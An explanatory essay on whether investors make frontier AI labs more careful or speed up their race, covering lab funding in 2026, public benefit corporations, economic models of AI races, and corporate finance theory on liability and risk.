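# Whether capital markets discipline or intensify the race between frontier AI labs

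## How frontier AI labs are funded, and the two claims about their investors

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. These companies commit tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to chips and data centres years before customers pay for the results. Only capital markets, very large companies or states can supply that much money. Capital markets are all the ways of raising money from investors, from a venture fund's first cheque to shares that anyone can buy on an exchange.

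Observers disagree about how this dependence affects safety. Some expect investors to make labs more careful, because investors want steady revenue and fear lawsuits and scandals. This is market discipline, meaning pressure from investors, lenders or insurers that makes risky conduct costly to the firm. Others expect investors to intensify race dynamics, in which each lab goes faster, or takes less care, because it expects rivals to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document that the lab Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, found race dynamics in the filing. Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

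### Where each lab gets its money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering raised about $93.5 billion, and seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) lists earlier backers including Amazon, venture firms such as Spark Capital and Menlo Ventures, and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi.

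OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Those three supplied about 90% of a round that reached $122 billion. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* reported that the company went back to private investors after chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026. By early November it had raised $11 billion of a planned $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

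Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division have no outside investors of their own. Their publicly traded parent companies fund them, mostly from advertising profits. Those profits have limits, and Google plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

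The leading Chinese labs are funded in equally varied ways. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Alibaba, a listed e-commerce and cloud company, funds its own Qwen models. Moonshot AI has relied on venture capital, some of it from Alibaba, while Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Several investors back more than one competitor, so they do not need one particular lab to win. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and the venture firm Sequoia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

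### What each kind of investor can gain and lose

Venture funds collect money from pension funds, universities and rich families, and buy shares in young companies. Most of those companies return little, so a fund depends on a few enormous successes. The most it can lose on a company is the money it invested. It gets that money back only when the company goes public, is sold or lets early investors sell their shares.

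A strategic investor is also a supplier, customer or rival of the lab. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell competing models of their own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, calculated from the final prospectus that the two had invested roughly $51 billion and had a paper gain of about $260 billion. Neither stake carries a vote. A strategic investor can profit from the lab's spending even if the shares disappoint. Anthropic, for example, has promised Amazon at least $110 billion in cloud business. But if the lab fails, the investor can lose both the value of its shares and the lab's orders. Strategic investors often pay in tranches, installments that fall due when the lab meets a condition. Nolan reported that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with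 $30 billion of it contingent on milestones.

Convertible notes are loans that the lender may exchange for shares on terms fixed in advance. The lender converts if the company does well, and keeps a claim that ranks ahead of the shareholders' if it does badly. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon can exchange its notes for shares at roughly $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on whether it lent the money in 2023 or 2024. At the $83 offering price, each dollar lent was worth roughly $40 or $16 in stock.

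An ordinary lender earns interest and can lose the principal, so it gains no more from a lab's huge success than from a modest one. Much of this borrowing is done by entities other than the labs. One financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by the chip company Broadcom, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by the adviser capefearadvisors that pieces the figures together from other companies' filings. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the principal instead of paying in cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found these terms in the contracts attached to Anthropic's IPO filing. A supplier that guarantees its customer's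 debts, or waits years for its rent, takes on a risk that banks would otherwise assess and charge for.

Employee share sales usually bring the lab no new money. Labs pay staff partly in shares. Before a listing, staff can turn these into cash only by selling them to private investors, as some Anthropic employees did, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The sales still help fund the lab because they let it pay researchers in shares and keep its cash for computing. Employees gain if the valuation rises and, unlike a fund with many holdings, may depend on one company for both their job and most of their wealth.

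Anyone can buy public shares, including savers who own them through a pension or an index fund. Holders can sell within seconds, and they bear the price swings. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock rose as much as 39% on its first day, closed up 17%, and fell more than 10% before trading opened the next morning. Shares in SoftBank, which owned about 13% of OpenAI in October by IT之家's count, fell 14.5% that same day. Swings in the public market may therefore affect a private lab's backers too.

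### Public benefit corporations

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things its directors must weigh: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its chosen purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

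Delaware law, which governs these companies, makes the duty loose because it doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance. Shareholders can, but in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The corporate form therefore does far more to protect directors who give up profit for safety than to compel them to do so. Axios expected some investors to discount Anthropic's stock because of this form.

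### How investors could make labs more careful

According to the discipline claim, when an unsafe model does damage, the lab's investors bear part of the cost, and they respond by demanding higher returns or withholding money. Managers who expect investors to react this way do more testing before they release a model. The cost can reach investors in several ways.

- Labs need paying customers, above all businesses, and a business that fears leaks or erratic behaviour can buy elsewhere. Lost sales lower the lab's valuation, so its owners must give up a larger slice of the company for the same investment. Nolan attributes part of Anthropic's popularity with companies to its focus on safety.
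- Courts and regulators can make a lab pay for harm, and whatever it pays comes out of the value of the shares. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, caps this motive. Once the damages exceed what the firm is worth, further harm costs its owners nothing.
- A scandal can cost a lab customers, staff and political goodwill even if no court ever awards damages.
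- A listed company has to publish its risks, and investors who dislike what they read can sell. Anthropic's prospectus concedes, for instance, that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".
- Investors can refuse. OpenAI at first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and scaled the plan back after a sell-off in AI shares, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In early December the company extended the smaller round, which it had still not filled, as Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, relayed from the Financial Times.

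OpenAI's trouble is good evidence that even a leading lab cannot dictate terms, but not that investors discipline labs over safety, since the reported cause was the price of AI shares. For investors to make labs safer, they must notice a danger, bear enough of the risk to care, and have some means of acting. The lab must then respond by making the model safer rather than by saying less about the problem. Investors seem least likely to bear enough of the risk when the potential harms are largest. The hazard externality is the part of the catastrophe risk from a lab's speed that falls on others and that the lab therefore ignores. An investor can ignore it for the same reason.

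### How investors could speed up the race

The opposing claim rests on valuations. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025 and about $1.5 trillion at its listing twenty months later, some 24 times as much. Investors who buy at such prices are betting on vast future profits. If they also believe that one lab will take most of those profits, a small lead or lag greatly changes what a lab is worth to them. What the winner gains over the losers then far exceeds what another month of testing would save. Axios thought a winner-take-all market unlikely and expected most institutional investors to hold the whole sector. A fund that owns every lab gains little when one takes customers from another but still gains when the whole sector grows faster, so broad ownership might reduce rivalry without slowing the labs down.

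Fundraising may also affect when labs release models. Investors judge a lab by its newest model and latest sales, which gives managers a reason to launch before they ask for money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's growth picked up after it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and talks on the new round followed in the autumn. That sequence fits the claim but doesn't establish it, because a lab would want to launch a good model anyway. Paying out investments in tranches could strengthen the link between fundraising and releases. The contracts that Rijo examined let Google tie $30 billion to revenue targets. Such targets don't set launch dates, but releasing a new model is an obvious way to meet them.

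Investors with short horizons respond to what they can see. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz called "not good growth", and traders in prediction markets marked the company down by about 4% on the news. With expectations this high, investors would see the effect of a three-month delay in the accounts immediately, but they would never see an accident that three months of testing had prevented.

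Researchers inside the labs who might object to a hasty release often own shares whose value depends on it, and a listing lets them sell those shares. This part of the claim involves the largest sums but has the least evidence about how people behave. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will donate 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That implies a combined holding of about $140 billion. The pledge weakens the founders' motive to enrich themselves, but a founder who wants to give away as much as possible still has a reason to want a high share price.

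### What would count as evidence

Both claims can be true. Investors might punish failures that customers notice, such as leaked data, but reward speed when the harms it risks are rare and fall mostly on third parties. Evidence about how investors respond to one kind of harm therefore doesn't show how they respond to the other.

The strongest evidence that investors discipline labs would be a case in which an investor changed the price or terms of a deal because of a safety problem and the lab then changed what it did. It would also support this claim if an accident reduced a company's market value by more than the accident's direct cost and managers responded with more care. Evidence that investors intensify the race would include testing periods that shrink before funding rounds and recover afterwards, contracts that pay on release, or internal messages in which managers cite investors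 as the reason for skipping a test. Investors mostly negotiate in private, so a lack of public examples is weak evidence against either claim.

A hurried launch by a highly valued lab is weak evidence of investors' influence, because the lab might have hurried under any funding if a rival was about to launch. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons with state money and no shareholders. Isolating the effect of investors requires comparing the present race with a hypothetical one between the same rivals, with the same technology, but funded by government budgets, a parent company's profits, or donations, which supported OpenAI when it began as a non-profit in 2015.

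Nobody can observe how the race would have gone under different funding. The closest substitute is to compare labs that are funded differently, such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But these labs also differ in age, products and leadership, and each reacts to the other's releases, so investor pressure on OpenAI may also speed up Google. Comparing labs also misses the effect of the total amount of money. Investors could make every lab somewhat more careful with each model and still bring dangerous models forward by years by paying for more labs and chips. If investors withdrew, states and the largest technology companies might replace some of the money, but how much is a guess.

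## What models of AI races say about bigger prizes and more money

Economists can model simplified AI races and change one condition at a time. The players in these models are labs or states, not investors, but a lab's valuation corresponds roughly to the prize (what the winner gains over the losers), and the money it raises corresponds to the compute it can use.

### A race in which skimping on safety buys speed

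*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model on which many later ones build. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, whatever precautions the losers took. If the AI fails, the disaster is equally bad for every team.

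Armstrong and colleagues model the prize through a quantity they call enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

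Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, which is worth more to it the higher the enmity. It is also more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. The two effects balance when

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 1, two teams take full precautions and there is no risk. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity cuts the risk with five teams to 20%.

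Information makes this race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. For two teams with the same maximum capability and enmity of 1, their formulas give a risk of zero when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak takes chances to compensate, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts safety to stay in front. More teams generally mean more danger, but when teams know only their own capabilities and skimping on safety gains them little, extra teams reduce the risk because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

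Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that capability can include money. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Money therefore makes the leader less careful if it helps the second-placed team catch up, and more careful if it goes to the leader. If it raises every team's capability by the same amount, the leader's safety doesn't change.

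In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score wins everything, however small its lead. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) replaced this rule with one in which a lead only improves a team's chances. Under most of the values they tried, races in which small leads mattered more were at least as dangerous as those in which they mattered less. When luck played a larger part, public information often made the race safer than private information did, because teams that knew they were far apart competed less. The surprising result about information thus depends on the race being nearly winner-take-all. Investors who expect a small technical lead to bring most of the profits are betting on this dangerous kind of race.

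### Making the prize smaller

Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to donate a large part of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020 to share the wealth more fairly. Bova and colleagues added it to Armstrong's model to see how it would affect safety.

The clause helps because the losers also put some value on the good causes, so losing to a rival is less bad for them. If firms regard a donation of the profits as 40% as bad as a disaster and pledge half of the windfall, the effective enmity falls by 37.5% and the leader takes more care. In a typical two-firm case, firms are better off pledging the entire windfall than having no clause, provided they regard the donation as at most 40% as bad as a disaster. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs.

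In this model, cutting the payoffs of winners and losers by the same proportion has no effect on safety. By the same logic, a stock-market boom that doubled the value of every outcome would not make the race more dangerous. It would have to raise the payoff from winning relative to losing. The model also leaves out shareholders, who in practice would be giving up the windfall and might pay less for shares in a lab that had agreed to give it up.

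### More labs, or more money for each lab

Investors can fund new labs or give more money to existing ones. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a June 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, distinguishes between the two. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the arrival of AGI.

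When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each firm puts a larger part of its share into speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

Giving each firm more resources also makes AGI arrive sooner, however many firms there are. The effect on the risk depends on a critical market size. Achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms when the market is below that size and a negative one when it is above, but the firms race in both cases. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it competes, so it may as well try to win.

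More money per firm lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the cutoff. With few firms, extra resources can pay for safety as well as capability, according to UChicago Harris. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that the effect changes sign at the cutoff, which implies that more money raises the risk when there are more firms. Another billion dollars for one of a few established labs could therefore bring AGI forward and still make it safer, while the same billion spent on founding a competitor would push the industry to favour speed over safety. Dziuda favours policies that limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

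Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that firms may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experiments, although they deploy too early when being first brings a large advantage.

### Gan's model of the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the labs' speed the prize could explain. The baseline model has three identical labs in a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

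In the model, each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. If labs spend 50% on capabilities, takeoff lasts 18 months. Halving that share lengthens takeoff only to about 22 months, because each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever it does, so a slower lab does its later research with more chips.

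The **hazard** is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. It comes partly from using a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both parts. At full speed, the hazard adds up to a 75% probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff, a number Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them.

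**The value of a month.** Delay gives safety research more time, but it also means more months of living with each dangerous model. The value of a month is the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. Gan calculates it by dividing the hazard that a little extra research adds by the time it saves. When labs spend half of their compute on research, the result is 8.3% a month. This is a reduction in accumulated hazard, not a drop of 8.3 percentage points in probability.

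If no catastrophe happens, every lab keeps a basic value and one lab wins an additional prize. In the baseline, the prize is three times a lab's basic value, or half the value of the whole industry. Arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning. With three labs, one that is a year ahead of both rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month's value exceeds a hurdle, which is what the lab loses by waiting. Each month of delay makes future profits worth 0.25% less, and this would be the entire hurdle if the three labs acted as one. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds (the hazard externality), which triples the hurdle to 0.75%. Waiting also lets rivals get ahead in the race for the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times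 the hurdle for labs acting together.

| Case in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize is a quarter of industry value | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, prize is three quarters of industry value | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
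| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their combined value. It lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 69. An investor who owned equal parts of all three labs would want this rule, since they would gain equally whichever lab won. But shares without votes, such as Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic, would not let an investor impose it.

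In the table, reducing the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The effect of adding labs depends on whether each one adds to the industry's total hazard. The table holds that total constant when more labs work at the same pace. If each extra lab brings its own hazard instead, labs may devote less compute to research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

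### How much the contest explains

In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing just the contest for the prize lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. If Gan first removes the hazard externality, so that each lab counts all the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

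The order in which Gan removes the two forces matters because they multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight, relative to the hazard, to what it gains from speed, including a better chance of the prize. When Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explained 69% of the gap if he removed it first and 20% if he removed it second, an average of 44%.

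These percentages come from Gan's assumptions, not from measurements of real labs. He assumed that racing labs spend half of their compute on research, and chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The 7.5% attributed to the contest is what remains after he subtracts the other two forces, so anything else that makes labs hurry, such as national rivalry or impatient owners, could account for part of it. For example, his discount rate is 3% a year. If owners wanted 24% a year, discounting and the hazard externality would account for 6% a month instead of 0.75%, leaving a little over 2% for the contest. The common-rule hurdle would also rise, so impatient investors would speed up even an industry that acted as one.

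In some cases no strength of contest makes labs choose the 50% share:

- Takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so hurrying through it saves more exposure. If Gan keeps the baseline strength of the contest instead of refitting it, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff spend the maximum of 95% on research.
- Having powerful models in use accounts for more than about 79% of the hazard, with training accounting for the rest.
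- The probability of catastrophe stays above about 49% even after a 12-month pause at the start, which means that extra time for safety research achieves little.
- The probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Discounting and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs past a 50% research share, with no contest at all.

The last case is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that the prize drives the race. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, though he expects the right number for his model to be higher because it assumes a takeoff at full speed. Someone who accepts the survey medians would conclude from this model that labs hurry mainly because they expect little danger and ignore most of it.

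### One careful lab, audits and the White House accord

Investors usually discipline labs one at a time, which achieves rather little in Gan's model. If one of the three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. In their model, a credible commitment to go slower and invest more in safety leads competitors to slow down too, and can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the prize, and rivals may even speed up after a small act of restraint if the prize is small compared with each lab's basic value.

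In Gan's model, if every lab has to put 25% of its compute into safety research, racing labs raise their capability research to the remaining 75% and stop serving customers. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would be 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. Pressure from customers or investors for more safety work could therefore reduce the danger while making the race faster.

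Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of safety measures: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because it does not reduce what each lab gains from going faster. The audits could still reduce the risk if they lead labs to do more or better safety research. Turning the four layers into law would make them compulsory but still let each lab choose its speed.

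In Gan's model, open source would slow the labs to the same pace as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise a danger shared by all. Real releases fall short of this because labs publish late and keep some findings private. Labs in the model also get their compute whether or not they publish, but a real lab that gives away its discoveries has less to offer investors.

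### Whether a shared catastrophe slows anyone down

It seems natural that a larger possible disaster would make competitors more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no such effect. His model has two players, which he takes to be states such as the United States and China, and each decides whether to deploy AGI before the other. Let V be the value of AGI, p the probability that it is safe, D the loss each player suffers if it is not, I the cost of the investment, and S the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. The expected payoffs are:

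- for the first to deploy, (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the other player, SpV − (1 − p)D

A player deploys when going first is better than going second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same either way, so it cancels out. Players therefore deploy once V exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S)p), however large the disaster. But going first has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D) ÷ ((1 − S)p). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region.

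Suppose the investment costs 10, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster costs each player 100, and the loser gets nothing. The players deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, although deployment doesn't pay until AGI is worth 37.5. If a disaster costs 200 instead, deployment doesn't pay until AGI is worth 62.5, but the players still deploy at 12.5.

The result depends on assuming that a disaster would hurt both players equally and that holding back would not make one less likely, because a player who waits expects the rival to deploy something just as dangerous. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the size of the disaster affects its choice. If a player believes that its own AI would be safer than the rival's, a larger potential disaster becomes a reason to deploy sooner. Tan attributes this reasoning to the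 heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An investor who believes in backing the safest lab could reason the same way.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion with a model in which two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the hazard is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back without a government forcing them to. A firm that pauses in this model can expect its rival to have a reason to pause too, which Tan's assumptions rule out.

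This restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. The longer a firm can keep a new capability secret before release, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Restraint is also harder for impatient firms, which care less about the future profits that a disaster would destroy. Investor pressure for quick returns would have the same effect if managers gave in to it.

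Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either by making the first player liable or by sharing the prize. To align deployment with both players' interests, the first player would have to put up collateral worth twice the loss D, which he concedes is impossible for a global catastrophe. Sharing the prize requires less money up front. In the example where the disaster causes a loss of 100, the second player would have to receive 40% of its value. Tan suggests a windfall clause in the form of a treaty.

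### Where investors would fit

The models by Armstrong, Gan, Tan, Fudenberg and Koh, Bova and colleagues, and Emery and colleagues include no investors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary how much money each firm has, but their summary of the model describes firms and public policies, not a financier who decides whom to fund. These models can therefore indicate what happens if the prize or the funding changes, but not whether investors cause the change or whether a lab would obey an investor who wanted more caution.

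A high valuation doesn't necessarily imply a large prize for winning the race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the labs' high valuations as a sign that their backers expect a very large market, but such a market need not have a single winner. If three equal labs were worth $1.5 trillion each, then in Gan's baseline, ignoring discounting and the chance of catastrophe, each valuation would consist of $750 billion that the lab keeps in any case and a one-in-three chance of a $2.25 trillion prize. The same valuations would fit equally well with a market in which every lab is sure of $1.5 trillion and has no prize to race for. The fall in one lab's valuation when a rival pulls ahead would be better evidence of the prize's size.

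These models are even harder to apply to funding, because most of them assume that labs have it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pay nothing for development. Tan's players pay an investment cost and deploy sooner when it is lower, so cheap capital would speed up his race. In Gan's model, compute keeps doubling every six months even if a lab stops its capability research, so it grows almost 3,000-fold over the 69 months of the common rule. Somebody would have to pay for those chips while the labs used less than a thousandth of their compute to improve their models. The customers who use nearly all the rest might cover some of the cost, but Gan leaves that revenue out of the labs' payoffs.

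A model with investors would have to make a lab's funding depend on what the lab does. If a successful launch raised a lab's valuation and let it buy more compute for the next launch, labs would have a reason to hurry long before anyone won the final prize. If investors withdrew money from labs that took risks, those labs would lose some of the compute they need to win. The first effect would speed up the race and the second would slow it down, and none of the models gives a reason to expect one rather than the other.

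## What corporate finance theory says about investors and risk

The race models leave out investors, but since the 1970s economists have studied how outside money changes the risks a firm takes. Their theories mostly concern ordinary companies, and whether they apply to AI labs depends on who would bear the losses.

### Gambling with lenders' money

Shareholders keep whatever a company is worth beyond its debts, but limited liability means they don't have to repay those debts if it fails. Jensen and Meckling (1976) imagined an entrepreneur who invests $10,000 and borrows $100 million, and compared his position to playing poker with borrowed money. He would favour ventures with enormous payoffs, however unlikely, because he would keep most of the gains and his lenders would bear most of the losses.

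For example, a firm might owe its lenders 100 and have to choose between a project that is certain to pay 110 and a risky one that is equally likely to pay 200 or nothing. The risky project is worth 10 less on average, but it raises the shareholders' expected payoff from 10 to 50 and cuts the lenders' from 100 to 50. Shareholders gain from such a switch, known as risk-shifting, whenever the lenders lose more than the firm as a whole does.

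The main reply, from Jensen and Meckling themselves, is that lenders who foresee the switch will pay only 50 for the promise of 100. The owner then ends up with 100, instead of the 110 he would have had if lenders could trust him to choose the safe project. Since he bears the cost of their distrust, he has a reason to limit his own freedom to switch. He can pay for an outside audit or accept covenants, which are clauses in the loan contract that restrict such things as dividends and further borrowing. Covenants never give complete protection, because a contract that covered every risky decision would practically put the lenders in charge of the company.

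This conflict is probably mild at the richest labs. Broadcom agreed to accept $42 billion of notes from Anthropic, which is less than 3% of the lab's value at its listing, so nearly all of that value would have to disappear before the notes lost money. Amazon's convertible notes let it gain from a success much as a shareholder does, so it has little reason to urge the caution that a lender normally would.

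Jensen and Meckling's reply also works only if the people who could lose negotiate terms before the firm gets the money. Most people whom an AI accident might harm have no contract with the lab, so they cannot charge it more for taking risks.

### Harm larger than a lab can pay for

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as if it equalled its assets. An injurer with $30,000 responds to a possible $100,000 judgment as it would to a $30,000 one. This can distort both the decision to take on a risky activity and the decision about how much to spend on safety. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

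In Shavell's model, more care costs more but makes an accident less likely. Society does best when a firm minimises

cost of care + probability of an accident × harm.

A firm that is liable for any harm it causes can lose no more than its assets. If the harm would exceed those assets, the firm considers only what it could lose when deciding how much care to take, so it takes less care than it should. Firms with few enough assets take no care, and above that point care rises with assets.

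In this example with invented numbers, a lab is deciding whether to release a model now or test it further. Launching now gains the lab $15 billion but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. Further testing cuts that chance to 0.2%, so to the lab's owners it is worth 0.8% of what they would lose in the accident.

| Most the owners can lose | What testing saves them | Gain from launching now | The lab's choice |
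|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (full liability) | 80 | 15 | Wait |
| 1,000 (the lab's equity) | 8 | 15 | Launch |
| 2,000 (the equity has doubled) | 16 | 15 | Wait |
| 2,000 (the gain from speed has doubled too) | 16 | 30 | Launch |

Testing lowers the chance of losing the lab's equity by 0.8 percentage points, so if launching early gains the lab a fixed 15, it waits once its equity exceeds 1,875. A rising valuation can therefore make a lab more careful by giving its owners more to lose. But investors may have raised the valuation because they expect larger profits from being first, which also makes speed more valuable. If launching early gains the lab 1.5% of its equity instead of a fixed amount, it launches early at any valuation, because that gain exceeds the expected loss of 0.8% that testing would prevent.

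The choice also depends on the legal rule. The table is based on strict liability, under which a lab pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If further testing met that standard, waiting would remove the liability, so a lab with equity of 1,000 would save 10 by waiting instead of 8. A lab would wait if its equity exceeded 1,500. Shavell concluded that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care, but by less under negligence than under strict liability.

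MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that this ranking reverses if care costs money, as testing does, and not just effort. A firm that might go bankrupt has an extra reason to spend money on care, since the courts would otherwise take that money after an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* traces this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard and notes that the effect matters less when accidents are rare. In the example, the effect lowers the cost of testing by at most 1%.

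Some labs may now be so rich that the judgment-proof problem applies to them only for extreme harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses figures from mid-2025 to consider a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid it, but Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, could plausibly have gone bankrupt unless its investors put in more money. The assessment of Anthropic is out of date, since the company's stock-market offering alone raised more than $80 billion. A harm of several trillion dollars would still exceed what Anthropic is worth.

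A company's market value overstates what victims of a catastrophe could collect, because much of that value reflects expected future profits, which the catastrophe could destroy. The owners would still lose that value, so a high valuation can deter recklessness even if it could never compensate the victims.

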